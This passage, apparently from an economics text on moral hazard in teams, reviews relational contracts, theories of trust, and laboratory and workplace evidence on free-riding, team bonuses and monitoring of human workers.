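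Radner (1986) found in a companion paper, *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, that efficient effort is possible if the partners care only about their average payoff over an infinite future. Such partners can wait for a very long record before they judge each other. The result does not hold if they discount the future at all, so it offers little reassurance about real partnerships.

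The difficulty comes from having to punish both partners together. If only one partner's effort were hidden, whatever he lost after a failure could go to the other, and the pair would lose nothing overall. As Radner and colleagues explain, when both efforts are hidden, both partners have to do well after a success and badly after a failure, so what one loses cannot go to the other. The pair may be able to avoid this loss if the results tend to show which partner slacked, as with the payments between Ann and Ben.

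### Promises that no court enforces

A relational contract is an understanding that the parties keep, without a court to enforce it, because breaking it would lose them future dealings. Like the threat to stop cooperating, it depends on repetition, but it lets the parties settle up in money. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) studies such promises between a principal and an agent, and shows that if circumstances stay the same from period to period, the two can do as well as possible by repeating the same agreement. A bonus, paid or withheld at once, replaces the spells of poor cooperation that did so much harm to the partners studied by Radner and colleagues.

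The size of a credible bonus depends on what the relationship is worth to the firm. Suppose a firm employs the two-person team, and luck makes output vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Everyone can see output, but nobody can prove it to a court. If the firm promises each member about 1.25 whenever output exceeds 2, both supply full effort. The firm then receives 2 a period on average and pays out an average of 1.25, since it owes the two bonuses only half the time. When the bonuses are due, it could save 2.5 by breaking its promise. If the members would then stop working for it, the firm would lose its profit of 0.75 a period, so it keeps its promise only if its discount factor is at least 0.77. A firm that expects to close soon therefore cannot make this promise credible.

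Kvaløy and Olsen (2013), in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, compare promised bonuses based on a team's total output with those based on each person's output. Even when no one is risk-averse, a less noisy measure helps because a bonus of a given size then gives each person more reason to work. This matters most when the value of the relationship limits how large a bonus the firm can offer.

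Workers who see each other's effort can also enforce an informal agreement to work, without the firm monitoring anyone. In Winter's two-worker project, each worker needs a bonus of 20 for success if they work together only once. If they expect to keep working together, with a discount factor of 0.9, and each will stop working once he has seen the other shirk, a bonus of 13.8 is enough.

Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, argue that this kind of long-term interaction explains why many workplaces use modest group incentives that would look too weak in a single period. Arya, Fellingham and Glover, in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, reach a similar conclusion for teams whose members repeat a task. They also give an example in which the firm does best by basing each manager's pay on both managers' results, even though neither manager's result contains information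 about the other's effort. Under Holmström's rule for a single period, the firm should ignore the colleague's result. With repetition, including it gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish him.

Colleagues can also pay each other bonuses. In *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, each member gets a fixed share of the output and bears the same share of everybody's effort costs. If Ann and Ben share equally and Ann rests on a day when Ben's work costs him 0.5, she owes him 0.25. If both work equally hard, their debts cancel. No court enforces the payment, so it cannot exceed what the team's future is worth to the person who owes it.

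This suggests who should own a team. A partnership keeps the payments small if everyone tends to be busy at the same time. If one person may be idle while the others work hard, it is better for a single member to own the whole output, preferably the one with the heaviest work, since he would otherwise be owed the largest bonuses. These arrangements reach the first best when members have private information about what their work can produce, but the team again needs a budget breaker when the private information is about how burdensome they find effort.

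### What counts as trust

Employees rely on the firm to pay a bonus they could not claim in court, and colleagues rely on each other to keep working. Writers disagree about whether this kind of reliance is trust.

The economist David Kreps, in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), treats delegated authority as trust supported by reputation. In his example, a woman decides whether to trust a man. If she trusts him and he honours that trust, each gains 10. If he abuses it, he gains 15 and she loses 5. If she does not trust him, neither gains anything. In a single encounter he would abuse her trust, so she does not offer it. Now suppose he keeps meeting people who know his record and will refuse to deal with him once he has abused anyone's trust. He then does at least as well by honouring trust if his discount factor is one third or more.

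Kreps adds that the reputation can belong to a firm. An owner who is about to retire still wants to protect the firm's good name, because a buyer will pay for it. This partly answers Hammond and Miller's objection that reputation cannot restrain an outsider in his last year of work, but it works only if buyers can tell whether the name is worth its price.

The political theorist Russell Hardin defines trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you to do something if I believe you will take my interests into account because you want our relationship to continue. Aghion and Tirole write that a principal can trust an agent when *α* is high, meaning that the agent's favourite project is likely to be good for the principal too. On Hardin's definition, that would not be trust if the agent just happened to like the same projects and gave no thought to the principal's interests.

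Oliver Williamson objected to the whole approach in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993). He argued that people who rely on each other because they expect to gain are taking a calculated risk, and that calling this trust only causes confusion. He disputed an example from the sociologist James Coleman, in which a London banker agrees within minutes, over the telephone, to advance £200,000 so that a Norwegian shipowner can get his ship out of a repair yard. Coleman saw this as trust, but Williamson thought the banker knew his customer and judged the loan to be a good one. He reserved the term "personal trust" for friends, families and lovers, who largely refrain from such calculations.

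In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust someone is to rely on his goodwill, which leaves one open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits, would have been disappointed if he had overslept, but not betrayed. Baier also saw trust as letting another person look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how he does it. That is close to delegation, but a principal who relies only on the agent's fear of losing his job would not be trusting him in her sense.

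These differences matter most when a relationship is about to end. A partner who works only to protect future dealings will slack on a job that both sides know is the last, whereas someone moved by goodwill may not. Experimenters can separate the two motives in the laboratory by telling participants which round is the last.

Trust here means relying on effort that one cannot verify and cannot enforce through a contract that a court would uphold. The definition does not depend on why the other party might be reliable. Partners who can only threaten to stop cooperating therefore still trust each other in this sense, though Williamson would call this a calculated risk rather than trust.

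### From hidden effort to trust

It is tempting to conclude that delegating work to a team must always be a matter of trust. The argument runs as follows.

1. In team production, nobody can verify how much effort each member made.
2. If nobody can verify an effort, no contract can enforce it.
3. Whoever delegates work to a team relies on its members' effort and loses if they withhold it.
4. To rely on effort that one can neither verify nor enforce, at the risk of a loss, is to trust.
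5. Therefore, whoever delegates work to a team has to trust it.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is false. Full effort by both members is an equilibrium under the group bonus, even though a court can enforce the bonus by measuring only output. The third premise can also fail. If the team misses the target, the principal owes nothing and keeps whatever it has produced, so she may even gain.

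Each member still risks working while a colleague does not. Someone who works fully while his colleague does nothing bears a cost of 0.5 and receives no bonus. The contract has therefore moved the risk from the principal to the team. A principal can remove this risk too, by paying enough to make work the only equilibrium. In Winter's project, that adds about 20 to the total bonus. The principal saves this amount when each worker can already count on the other to work.

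We can repair the argument by changing the second premise to say that no enforceable payment, based on anything a court can establish, makes the effort worthwhile. The revised premise is true only in some circumstances.

When luck affects output, contracts can still come close to the first best by imposing very large fines for very poor results. When team members have no savings, a group bonus can still motivate them because it requires no fines. Contracts can fall short when both conditions hold, as in the team of ten whose rewards had to come out of its own output. A wealthy principal has more room to offer rewards. *Moral Hazard in Teams With Limited Punishments and Multiple Outputs* (Quintero, 2004) finds that when punishments are limited, the cheapest incentives are high bonuses paid only for extreme results, so the principal must be able to afford a large payment when one falls due.

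Collusion can also make the amended premise true. Whoever collects the forfeits may bribe a team member to slack, and his colleagues then depend on honesty that the contract does not secure. How serious this is depends on whether the parties can enforce a secret agreement. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the client does well even though her workers can collude, because she chooses a contract that makes collusion unprofitable.

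The case for the amended premise is strongest when nobody can prove what the output was. A court then cannot enforce any payment that depends on results, so the parties are left with relational contracts. The principal has to rely on the workers' effort, but the workers also have to rely on her to pay. In the example where the firm could save 2.5 by breaking its promise, the workers have already made their effort when the firm decides whether to pay, so they take at least as much risk as the firm does.

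Watson notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that all enforcement is at some level self-enforcement, since judges and officials also need reasons to do their jobs. If that were enough to make every contract rest on trust, then even buying a sack of flour would rest on trust, and trust would have nothing to do with hidden effort.

Even where the amended premise holds, it applies only to the effort that contracts cannot secure. Two colleagues who share their output equally will each supply half the first-best effort out of self-interest, so they need trust only for the other half. If both raise their effort from 0.5 to 1, each gains 0.125, but a member who does so alone loses 0.125.

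## Laboratory experiments with human teams

In an ordinary workplace, it is hard to tell whether people supply more effort than self-interest requires, because nobody else knows how burdensome they find the effort. In a laboratory, participants usually choose a number that stands for effort, and the experimenter sets how much money each number costs them and shows them the amounts in a table. The experimenter can then calculate what a selfish person would choose and what would be best for the group, and compare both with what people do.

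### Paying groups of six

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared several ways of paying a team. They recruited 408 students at New York University, nearly all of whom worked in groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, every student privately chose an effort *e* between 0 and 100, at a cost of *e*²/100. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random amount between −40 and 40, and each unit sold for 1.5. Participants saw the group's output but never another member's choice. The same groups then played 25 more rounds under a different payment scheme.

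At effort *e*, an extra unit of effort adds 1.5 to the group's revenue and costs the member *e*/50, so the efficient effort is 75 each. If the six members share revenue equally, the member who supplies the extra unit gets only 0.25 of the 1.5, and a selfish member stops at 12.5 whatever the others do. The group bonus lets the six share all the revenue if output reaches 450 and otherwise gives each of them about 1. Under competition, the group with the lower output pays a transfer to the other group. Under the individual wage, each member receives 112.5, or 18.75 if a random check finds an effort below 75.

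| Scheme | Predicted effort | Predicted payoff per round | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 12.5 | 17 | Average effort fell from 35 to 19 |
| Group bonus, target of 450 | 75 | 3.5 | Output collapsed after repeated failures |
| Competing groups | 75 | 56 | Highest average output of the group schemes |
| Wage with a 70% chance of a check | 75 | 56 | Median effort of 75 |
| Wage with a 30% chance of a check | 0 | 84 | Median effort near zero after experience of the 70% check |

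Under equal sharing, people began with nearly three times the selfish effort and ended about 6 units above it. Nalbantian and Schotter note that contributions usually fall in public goods experiments too, where people decide how much to give to a common fund. They cite a review by the economist John Ledyard, which found that contributions start at about half the efficient level and fall to about 11%. The theory therefore predicts later effort much better than initial effort. The averages do not show why effort fell. Participants may have gradually learned that slacking paid, or cooperative people may have given up when others did not match them.

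The group bonus, the scheme with which Holmström restored the first best, did badly. Groups that switched to it from equal sharing raised their effort at first, but their output fell sharply once they had missed the target often enough. Nalbantian and Schotter compared them with groups under gainsharing, which uses the group's own past output as the target. After allowing for how each group had started, they found that members under the group bonus supplied about 17 fewer units of effort in the last five rounds.

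The terms of this bonus were harsh. Because of luck, a group in which everyone supplies 75 still misses the target about half the time. A member who supplies 75 nets about 61 if the group succeeds and loses about 55 if it fails, so he averages only 3.5, compared with the 17 he could have had by slacking under equal sharing. If one member supplies less than 35, the group cannot reach the target even if the other five supply 75 each and have the best possible luck. People supplied 35 on average in their first round of equal sharing.

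The bonus still did much worse than competition when Nalbantian and Schotter tried a target of 240 and a version without luck, so harsh terms do not fully explain its failure. Without luck, the scheme is essentially the bonus in Holmström's model, and its weakness seems to be that it relies on each member's confidence in the others. Nalbantian and Schotter conclude that an efficient equilibrium is of little use if a colleague's slight mistake makes working costly.

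Competition keeps the money among the twelve people in the two groups. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem because pay depends on two outputs instead of one, and each group in effect serves as the other's budget breaker. Holmström argued that competition is useful only for the information it reveals, and here it reveals none because each group's luck is independent. The experiment suggests that competition also has a practical advantage his argument leaves out, because a group can usually match its rival's output. When everyone's effort has fallen to 40, an extra unit still improves a group's chance of winning, whereas under the group bonus no member could lift the group to 450 even by supplying 100. Still, average effort in the competing groups stayed below 60 throughout, well short of the predicted 75, and Nalbantian and Schotter warn that competition can discourage cooperation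 between groups that depend on each other.

Slacking under equal sharing also carried over to the next scheme. In nearly every round, groups that had started with equal sharing supplied less effort under the new scheme than groups that had started with that scheme. Groups that had done well under another scheme still slacked when moved to equal sharing, like the other groups. An employer who replaces a failing scheme may therefore get less from the new one than its incentives would suggest, at least for a while.

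The results for monitoring come from only 30 people, but they fit the theory closely. An effort of 75 costs 56.25, and a person caught slacking loses 93.75, so slacking is profitable unless the chance of a check is at least 60%. Median effort was at the efficient level with a 70% chance of a check. With a 30% chance, participants who had already experienced the stricter checks almost stopped working, while those who started with the lax checks sometimes supplied more than the predicted zero. Nalbantian and Schotter conclude that monitoring works only if it is frequent and therefore expensive. This conclusion depends on the modest penalty they chose. If being caught cost 190 instead of 93.75, a selfish worker would supply 75 even with a 30% chance of a check.

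### Choosing a monitor

Alchian and Demsetz argued that teams would need a specialist monitor with a claim on the output, and Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011) tested this in *Monitoring in Teams*. Their participants worked in teams without monitoring, with a central monitor and with peer monitoring. With enough monitoring, members earned according to their own effort, so even a selfish person gained by working. The participants then voted on whether to employ the central monitor, who kept a fixed share of the output, or to monitor each other. Peer monitoring let them keep the monitor's share, but each member could leave the monitoring to the others.

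Participants usually voted to monitor each other, and turned to the specialist when they could not manage it. Grosse and colleagues report that some teams resisted the central monitor and overcame the free-riding problem themselves, but that something like Alchian and Demsetz's firm also emerged in one situation. The specialist was thus a fallback for these teams, a weaker role than Alchian and Demsetz gave him. The vote also left out one of the main worries about such a monitor, that he might try to take more than his share, because his share was fixed.

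*Limiting the Leader* (Boosey, Isaac and Ramalingam, 2022) adds the temptation for a leader to take money from her team. Each member of a team of four receives 20 units and decides how many to invest. Investments grow by 60%, and the team normally divides the proceeds equally, so each unit returns only 0.4 to the person who invested it. Before anyone invests, a randomly chosen leader can announce monitoring, which gives each member a share proportional to their investment. She can also announce a sum of any size that she will take for herself before the team divides the rest. Both announcements are binding.

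If the leader does not monitor, selfish members keep their 20 units, but she can still invest her own and claim all the proceeds, which come to 32. If she monitors, everybody can gain, but each person's share of the gain depends on how much she claims.

| | Leader's payoff | Payoff of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring, only the leader invests | 32 | 20 |
| Free monitoring, claim of 24, all invest fully | 50 | 26 |
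| Free monitoring, claim of 48, all invest fully | 68 | 20 |
| Monitoring at a cost of 20, claim of 32, all invest fully | 36 | 24 |

A selfish member invests everything if the claim is below 24 and nothing if it is above 48. In between, investing is worthwhile only if he expects the others to invest too, so theory alone does not determine how much the leader can claim before members stop investing. Boosey and colleagues proposed that members would stop once the claim exceeded a fair level, which the researchers put at 24 when monitoring is free and 32 when it costs 20.

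Each version of the experiment had 16 teams playing for 20 periods. Investment under monitoring collapsed when the leader claimed more than the fair amount, although members would often have earned more by continuing to invest together. When monitoring was free, just under half of the leaders raised investment towards the efficient level, nearly always by monitoring constantly and keeping their claims fair. The others claimed too much or monitored too rarely. When monitoring cost 20, fewer than a quarter of leaders succeeded, mainly because many rarely monitored.

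Their reluctance makes sense given the payoffs. A leader who pays for monitoring and makes the fair claim gains 4 if the others invest, but ends up with 12 instead of 32 if they refuse. If she expects them to make the same choice as one another, she should take the risk only when she is at least 83% sure they will invest. A claim of 24 would be safer, but it would leave her with 30, less than she can get without monitoring.

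In a further version with no leader, monitoring started automatically whenever the team's revenue covered the monitoring cost of 20. Investment rose rapidly towards the maximum, so the cost alone did not prevent cooperation. Boosey and colleagues do not treat this version as a strict control, because it removed both the leader's claim and her choice to monitor. They also describe two earlier experiments in which a leader divided the output. In one, leaders refrained from taking too much, and free-riding fell sharply. In the other, the team produced more, but the leader received nearly all of the gain. Giving the monitor a claim on the output therefore seems to work when something limits that claim, and in these teams the limit was often the other members' willingness to stop investing.

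Members may also care about how monitoring feels. *Harnessing the Power of Social Incentives to Curb Shirking* compares several remedies for shirking that rely on social pressure and finds that they raised productivity by similar amounts. But only those that let people chat were at least as popular as having no remedy. A remedy that workers dislike may not last if teams can choose how they work or workers can leave, even if it is as productive as the others.

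### The hidden costs of control

Resentment could also reduce effort directly. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied a principal who can impose a minimum on the agent before the agent chooses how much to do for her. A selfish agent would do nothing without a minimum, so imposing one can only help the principal. Yet most agents responded to the minimum by doing less. When asked about their feelings, most of those who had reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

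The principal does not necessarily lose by this, because the minimum also forces selfish agents to do something. For example, suppose four out of ten agents would do nothing if left free and the other six would supply 30 each, but those six would supply only 20 each if the principal imposed any minimum.

| Minimum | Four selfish agents | Six willing agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 180 |
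| 5 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| 20 | 80 | 120 | 200 |

A low minimum offends the willing agents and gets little from the selfish ones, whereas a high minimum gets enough from the selfish agents to make up for the offence. Falk and Kosfeld likewise found that the principal's payoff neither rose nor fell steadily as control changed. So even in their data, the fact that most agents reduced their effort does not mean that control is always a mistake.

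The existence of hidden costs is more certain than how often they outweigh the benefits. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated Falk and Kosfeld's treatments with low and medium minimums four times, using 476 participants. They largely confirmed that agents hold back when a principal controls them, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the control, unlike in the original experiment. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the results from laboratories in different countries as mixed. They suggest that a country's institutions might affect how people react to control, but note that systematic evidence is lacking.

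Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found evidence on why people may exaggerate the hidden costs of control. They gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks how motivated one would be in various imaginary work situations. The answers resembled those in the original study, even though the choices made for money did not. The researchers then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits of control.

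One explanation is that an agent paid a flat fee can be generous at no expense to himself. A required minimum then has little selfishness to correct, and an agent who feels insulted by it can retaliate without losing money. Either way, asking employees how they would react to closer control is likely to overstate how badly they would react when their own money is at stake.

### When more checking reduces effort

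Unlike a minimum, which removes some of the agent's options, a random check leaves him free to slack and risk being caught. Its effect also depends on circumstances. In *Does monitoring decrease work effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2008), most agents worked harder when the principal monitored them, but some reduced their effort when monitoring went above a certain level.

In this experiment, described in a 2004 working paper, the agent performs a real task. He moves along a curve on a screen to reach as high a point as he can, and may pay to move faster. He earns 100 if he reaches 75 or if nobody checks him. If he is checked, he earns 60 for reaching at least 40 but less than 75, and 20 for reaching less than 40. Reaching 75 costs him about 20 on average, while reaching 40 costs nothing. An agent who settles for 40 therefore saves about 20 but loses 40 if he is checked, so a selfish agent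 aims for 75 only if the chance of a check is at least 50%.

The principal chooses the probability of a check. Checks are free up to a probability of 20%, after which the cost rises to 15 at 50% and 84 at 100%. In one version, she earns 2.5 for every unit the agent produces. With a selfish agent, she would net 72.5 by choosing 50% and less than 10 by choosing any lower probability. In another version, she receives a fixed fee, so the agent has less reason to think greed motivates her checks.

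Dickinson and Villeval also varied how well principals and agents knew each other. Some agents met a different anonymous principal each time. Others kept the same principal, introduced themselves beforehand and knew that they could discuss their decisions afterwards. The economist Bruno Frey had suggested that monitoring would discipline strangers but destroy goodwill between people with a personal relationship.

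The results partly support this. Checks disciplined both acquaintances and strangers, and principals did not trust either group enough to go without them. Even when the principal showed no willingness to check, a significant proportion of agents reached 75, which selfish agents would not have done. Monitoring displaced this goodwill only when the chance of a check was above 50%, the principal and agent had met, and the principal profited from the agent's output.

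Above 50%, extra checks cannot get more out of a selfish agent, who is already aiming for 75. They can only cost the principal money and annoy an agent who would have worked anyway. The experiment is therefore evidence against excessive monitoring more than against monitoring itself. It also differs from the case of Aghion and Tirole's engineer, who may investigate less even without feeling distrusted.

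A principal may even gain from being able to threaten punishment but choosing not to. Dickinson and Villeval describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and John List in which an explicit threat to punish shirking made people behave less trustworthily. When the other party could have made the threat but chose not to, people took this as a sign of trust and reciprocated. This suggests that removing the power to punish would also remove a way for principals to show trust.

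### Small sums, strangers and real work

All these experiments involve small sums. Nalbantian and Schotter's participants earned about $14 or $15 for 50 rounds, at most 30 cents a round. Boosey and colleagues paid an average of $16.39, of which $7 was for turning up. When slacking gains a person only a few cents, generosity and spite cost little. Someone who works at full effort alongside idle colleagues in a laboratory might not do so when a year's pay is at stake, and a participant who acts out of anger does not risk losing a job.

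Most participants were also anonymous to each other. Nalbantian and Schotter acknowledge that real workers talk, establish norms and enforce them on one another, and they cite earlier experiments in which communication dramatically changed behavior. The decline under equal sharing therefore occurred among people who could not identify a slacker or speak to him. These conditions closely match the assumptions of Holmström's model, but few workplaces match them so closely.

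Choosing a number also differs from working because the choice costs money but isn't tiring and gives no one a sense of pride. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti (2015) maintain that evidence of free-riding in teams is limited and that team incentives have proved particularly effective, including in laboratory experiments. One of the experiments they cite, by Frans van Dijk and colleagues, had people perform an actual task. Their argument is a serious challenge to applying figures from chosen-effort experiments directly to firms.

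With real tasks, however, the experimenter no longer knows how much participants dislike the effort. A participant with nothing else to do for an hour may find a task on the screen more pleasant than sitting still. If he works hard for a small share of the group's earnings, this does not necessarily show that he resisted a temptation to slack. Dickinson and Villeval partly dealt with this by charging for speed, which gave effort a known monetary cost but did not measure how boring or enjoyable it was.

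Participants also know they are in an experiment, and may behave as they think a decent person should. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* examined real labour markets, using data from nearly 3,000 households, and found little evidence that control has harmful effects.

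## Evidence from workplaces

Many employers keep records of output, such as sales, patient visits or garments sewn. Researchers have used these records to see how output changes with pay, colleagues or supervision. The workers have real jobs and wages at stake, but researchers do not know how burdensome they find the effort.

### Doctors who pool their earnings

Medical partnerships can show whether people work less as their share of the income shrinks. In 1978 the research company Mathematica surveyed 957 American group practices and 6,353 of their doctors. The data include each doctor's weekly office visits, the size of the group, and how closely pay followed a doctor's own output, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (perfectly).

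Gaynor and Gertler (1990), in *Moral Hazard in Partnerships*, assume that a doctor keeps a fraction *α* of the revenue he brings in and puts the rest into a pool, which all *n* members share equally. From an extra dollar of revenue he therefore receives

*α* + (1 − *α*)/*n*

If the group pools everything, *α* is zero and a doctor receives 1/*n*, as in the equal-sharing examples. In the data, one step up the pay scale raised a doctor's office visits by about 10%, while having ten more colleagues reduced them by about 6%.

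Gaynor and Pauly (1987), in *Alternative Compensation Arrangements and Productive Efficiency in Partnerships*, used the same survey and found effects in the same direction. One step up the scale raised visits by about 3%, and doubling the size of the group lowered them by about 14%. They compared doctors who worked the same number of hours, so their estimates exclude any tendency for better-rewarded doctors to work longer. This may explain part of the gap between 3% and 10%.

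These results suggest that doctors respond to their share, but the effect of group size looks too large for the share alone to explain. The average practice scored about 6 on the pay scale and had a little over 20 doctors. If a score of 6 means *α* is 0.6, a doctor in a group of 20 gets 62 cents of each extra dollar. One step up the scale would raise this to 71.5 cents, and Gaynor and Gertler associate that step with 10% more visits. Ten more colleagues would lower the doctor's share only to 61.3 cents, which at the same rate should reduce visits by less than 1%.

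Most of the 6% must therefore have another cause. Doctors in a large practice may know less about how hard their colleagues work, or large practices may treat patients who need longer appointments. The 1/*n* effect should be strongest in small groups that pool everything, where going from two members to four cuts each doctor's share of an extra dollar from 50 cents to 25. Mathematica oversampled large groups, where this effect is weak.

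Doctors also choose which practice to join. If hard-working doctors look for groups that reward hard work, visits will rise with the pay scale even if pay doesn't change anyone's behaviour. To try to remove this effect, both studies used doctors' stated preferences, such as how much they valued a regular income, to predict how their groups would pay them. The studies then compared visits with the predicted pay arrangements.

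This works only if the preferences affect visits solely through pay. I have some doubt about that, since a doctor who wants a steady income may also want a quieter life. But Gaynor and Gertler found no significant direct link between this preference and visits. They also found that doctors differed at least as much within groups as between them, which one would not expect if the hardest workers had gathered in the same practices.

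Gaynor and Gertler explain the pooling as a form of insurance. Doctors who attached the least importance to a regular income worked in groups that averaged 7.3 on the pay scale, compared with 5.4 for those who attached the most. Gaynor and Gertler estimate that moving from the lowest to the highest importance reduced a doctor's visits by 872 a year, or nearly 23%. The lost fees were about $12,000, almost 11% of the average doctor's gross income. This figure overstates the doctors' loss because they also had less work to do.

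Later versions of this research support the main finding. In *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships*, Gaynor and Gertler (1995) again report that sharing revenue significantly reduced doctors' effort. In *Compensation and Productive Efficiency of Partnerships*, Gaynor and Pauly (1990) used a different statistical method and still found that incentives affected productivity. In their working paper, they had also found that groups with a closer link between pay and output used their staff and time more efficiently. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, in the published article they found an effect on the number of visits but not on measured technical efficiency.

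A 1980 study of legal partnerships by Arleen Leibowitz and Robert Tollison, cited by Gaynor and Pauly, found shirking when partners' shares did not depend on their own productivity.

Medical practices are not good examples of team production, however. It is easy to count how many patients each doctor sees, and Gaynor and Gertler found no significant evidence that a doctor's output depended on who his colleagues were. A practice that wanted stronger incentives could pay each doctor for his own visits. The survey therefore shows how people respond to shared pay, but not how well a team can perform when only its total output can be observed.

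### When employers introduce team pay

Performance improved in three firms that introduced team pay, which seems to contradict the evidence from doctors. *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studies a garment plant that moved its workers from individual to group piece rates over three years. *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) studies a monthly bonus that depended on the performance of the whole airline. *Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which a German bakery chain gave a team bonus to randomly selected shops.

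| | Garment plant | Continental Airlines | Bakery chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shared the reward | A sewing team | 35,000 hourly employees | The staff of one shop |
| Comparison | Individual and team production at the same plant | Airports with and without eligible workers | Randomly chosen shops and the rest |
| Worker's reward for extra output | Fell from the full piece rate to a share of it | Rose from nothing to almost nothing | Rose from nothing to a share of the bonus |
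| What a selfish worker would do | Work less | Change very little | Work somewhat harder |
| What happened | Productivity rose 14% | Performance rose | Sales rose 3% |

The bakery result is consistent with free-riding. The chain had 1,300 employees in 193 shops, an average of nearly seven per shop. Someone who receives a seventh of a bonus has less reason to work than someone who receives all of it, but more than someone on a fixed wage. The result is also consistent with Holmström's theorem, which rules out full effort but allows a shared bonus to increase effort.

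The bakery study is also the most convincing of the three, because the shops did not choose whether to take part. Sales and the number of customers served both rose by 3%, so the staff seem to have served more people without selling much more to each. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of profit. When the chain later extended the bonus to the remaining shops, their performance caught up, which Friebel and colleagues take as a sign that the effect lasts.

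#### Thirty-five thousand people and one bonus

Continental's result is much harder to explain by self-interest. The airline began the scheme in February 1995 and paid each employee $65 in a successful month. If one gate agent's slacking reduced the chance of a bonus by one in a thousand, it would cost him 6.5 cents a month. The 2000 version of *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* compares airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with airports where they were not. This controls for anything that changed at both kinds of airport, such as the weather or demand for flights, but not for other changes that affected only Continental's staff.

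Knez and Simester argue that the scheme worked because employees were organised in autonomous groups, whose members could monitor one another. Employees who load the same aircraft or board its passengers can usually see who is delaying it. Holmström's theorem assumes that nobody has this information, so it does not rule out better results in teams that use it.

Mutual monitoring cannot be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the hundred people at one airport agreed to slack off, and this reduced the chance of the bonus by five percentage points. Each would lose an average of $3.25 a month, so even perfect monitoring within the airport would leave the group with little financial reason to hurry. The bonus may also have shown employees what managers wanted, or given colleagues an acceptable reason to complain about a slow worker.

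The bakery study found less evidence for peer pressure. Friebel and colleagues conclude that peer pressure did little to overcome free-riding, and that the way workers' efforts reinforced each other mattered more. If one assistant stops restocking the shelves, another has less to sell, so even a selfish worker has more reason to keep working. Bakery staff also share a bonus with people on other shifts, whom they cannot watch, whereas an aircraft's ground crew work at the same time.

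#### Why output rose at the garment plant

The garment plant is the hardest case for a simple theory of free-riding to explain. Average productivity rose by 14% after workers moved from individual piece rates to teams, even though each worker then received only a fraction of the reward for sewing faster.

One possibility is that teams made each person's work more productive, since members could help each other and move to wherever work was piling up. Suppose the cost of effort is the same as in Stole's example, so that a person working alone supplies an effort of 1 and produces 1. Six people working separately would produce 6. If they formed a team, shared its output equally and each slacked as much as was in their own interest, they would produce only 1 in total. Teamwork would have to make each unit of effort about 2.6 times as productive for the team to produce 14% more than its members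 did separately.

Even then, the team would produce only a sixth of its first-best output. Output can therefore rise after a change to team pay without contradicting Holmström's theorem, which compares what a team achieves with what the same team could have achieved. A firm can gain by accepting some slacking in return for a better way of working.

A gain of 2.6 times seems implausibly large for sewing, so something else probably limited the slacking. If people's effort responds less to pay than in this example, a smaller improvement would be enough. Workmates may also have put pressure on one another, and people who expected to sew together for months had reason to keep an informal agreement.

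Hamilton and colleagues also found that highly productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them earned less by doing so. Because these workers were already at the plant, moving them into teams could not by itself have raised the plant's output. But volunteers may have been unusually good at working with others. The earliest teams gained the most and later ones gained less, so an employer who forced everyone into teams at once might gain less than these results suggest.

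These three employers also chose to try team pay, presumably because they thought it would suit their work. The bakery chain picked shops at random, which does not remove this selection among employers. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of team pay at firms that have avoided it, or at firms that tried it and would not let researchers publish the results.

### Being seen by colleagues

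In *Peers at Work* (2009), Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti used a supermarket chain's checkout records to study pressure from colleagues. Cashiers earned an hourly wage, so each had a reason to work slowly and leave more customers for the others to serve, even though they did not share a bonus.

Mas and Moretti used checkout records to measure how fast each cashier scanned items and estimated each one's usual speed. They compared shifts as fast cashiers joined or left, and found that the others worked faster when a fast colleague was present. If the colleagues on a shift were on average 10% more productive, a cashier's own speed rose by roughly 1.5%.

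Cashiers at neighbouring tills often face the same way, so one can watch the other without being watched. Mas and Moretti found that a cashier worked faster when a fast colleague could see her, but not when she could see him and he could not see her. If she had been learning from him or trying not to be outdone, seeing him should have made her work faster. She seems instead to have been avoiding his disapproval, which did not require her to know exactly how fast he was working.

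Cashiers responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. This fits the theory of repeated dealings, since a colleague one meets every day has more chances to retaliate. A simpler explanation is that people care more about the opinion of those they know well, and the checkout records can't be used to distinguish between the two.

If workers speed up by 1.5% when their colleagues are 10% faster, slow workers will not catch up with fast ones. A supermarket can still gain cheaply by changing which tills people use or which shifts they work, and it gains most if fast cashiers stand where they can see the others.

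### Secret changes in supervision

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor tested the effect of supervision at a company whose call centres raised money. Callers earned more if they reported more successful calls, so they could gain by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company used audits to catch false reports and, for the experiment, varied the audit rate without telling the callers.

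Many callers made more false claims when they noticed that audits had become rarer, as a selfish employee would, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Employees who felt the company treated them well were less inclined to take advantage of weaker supervision.

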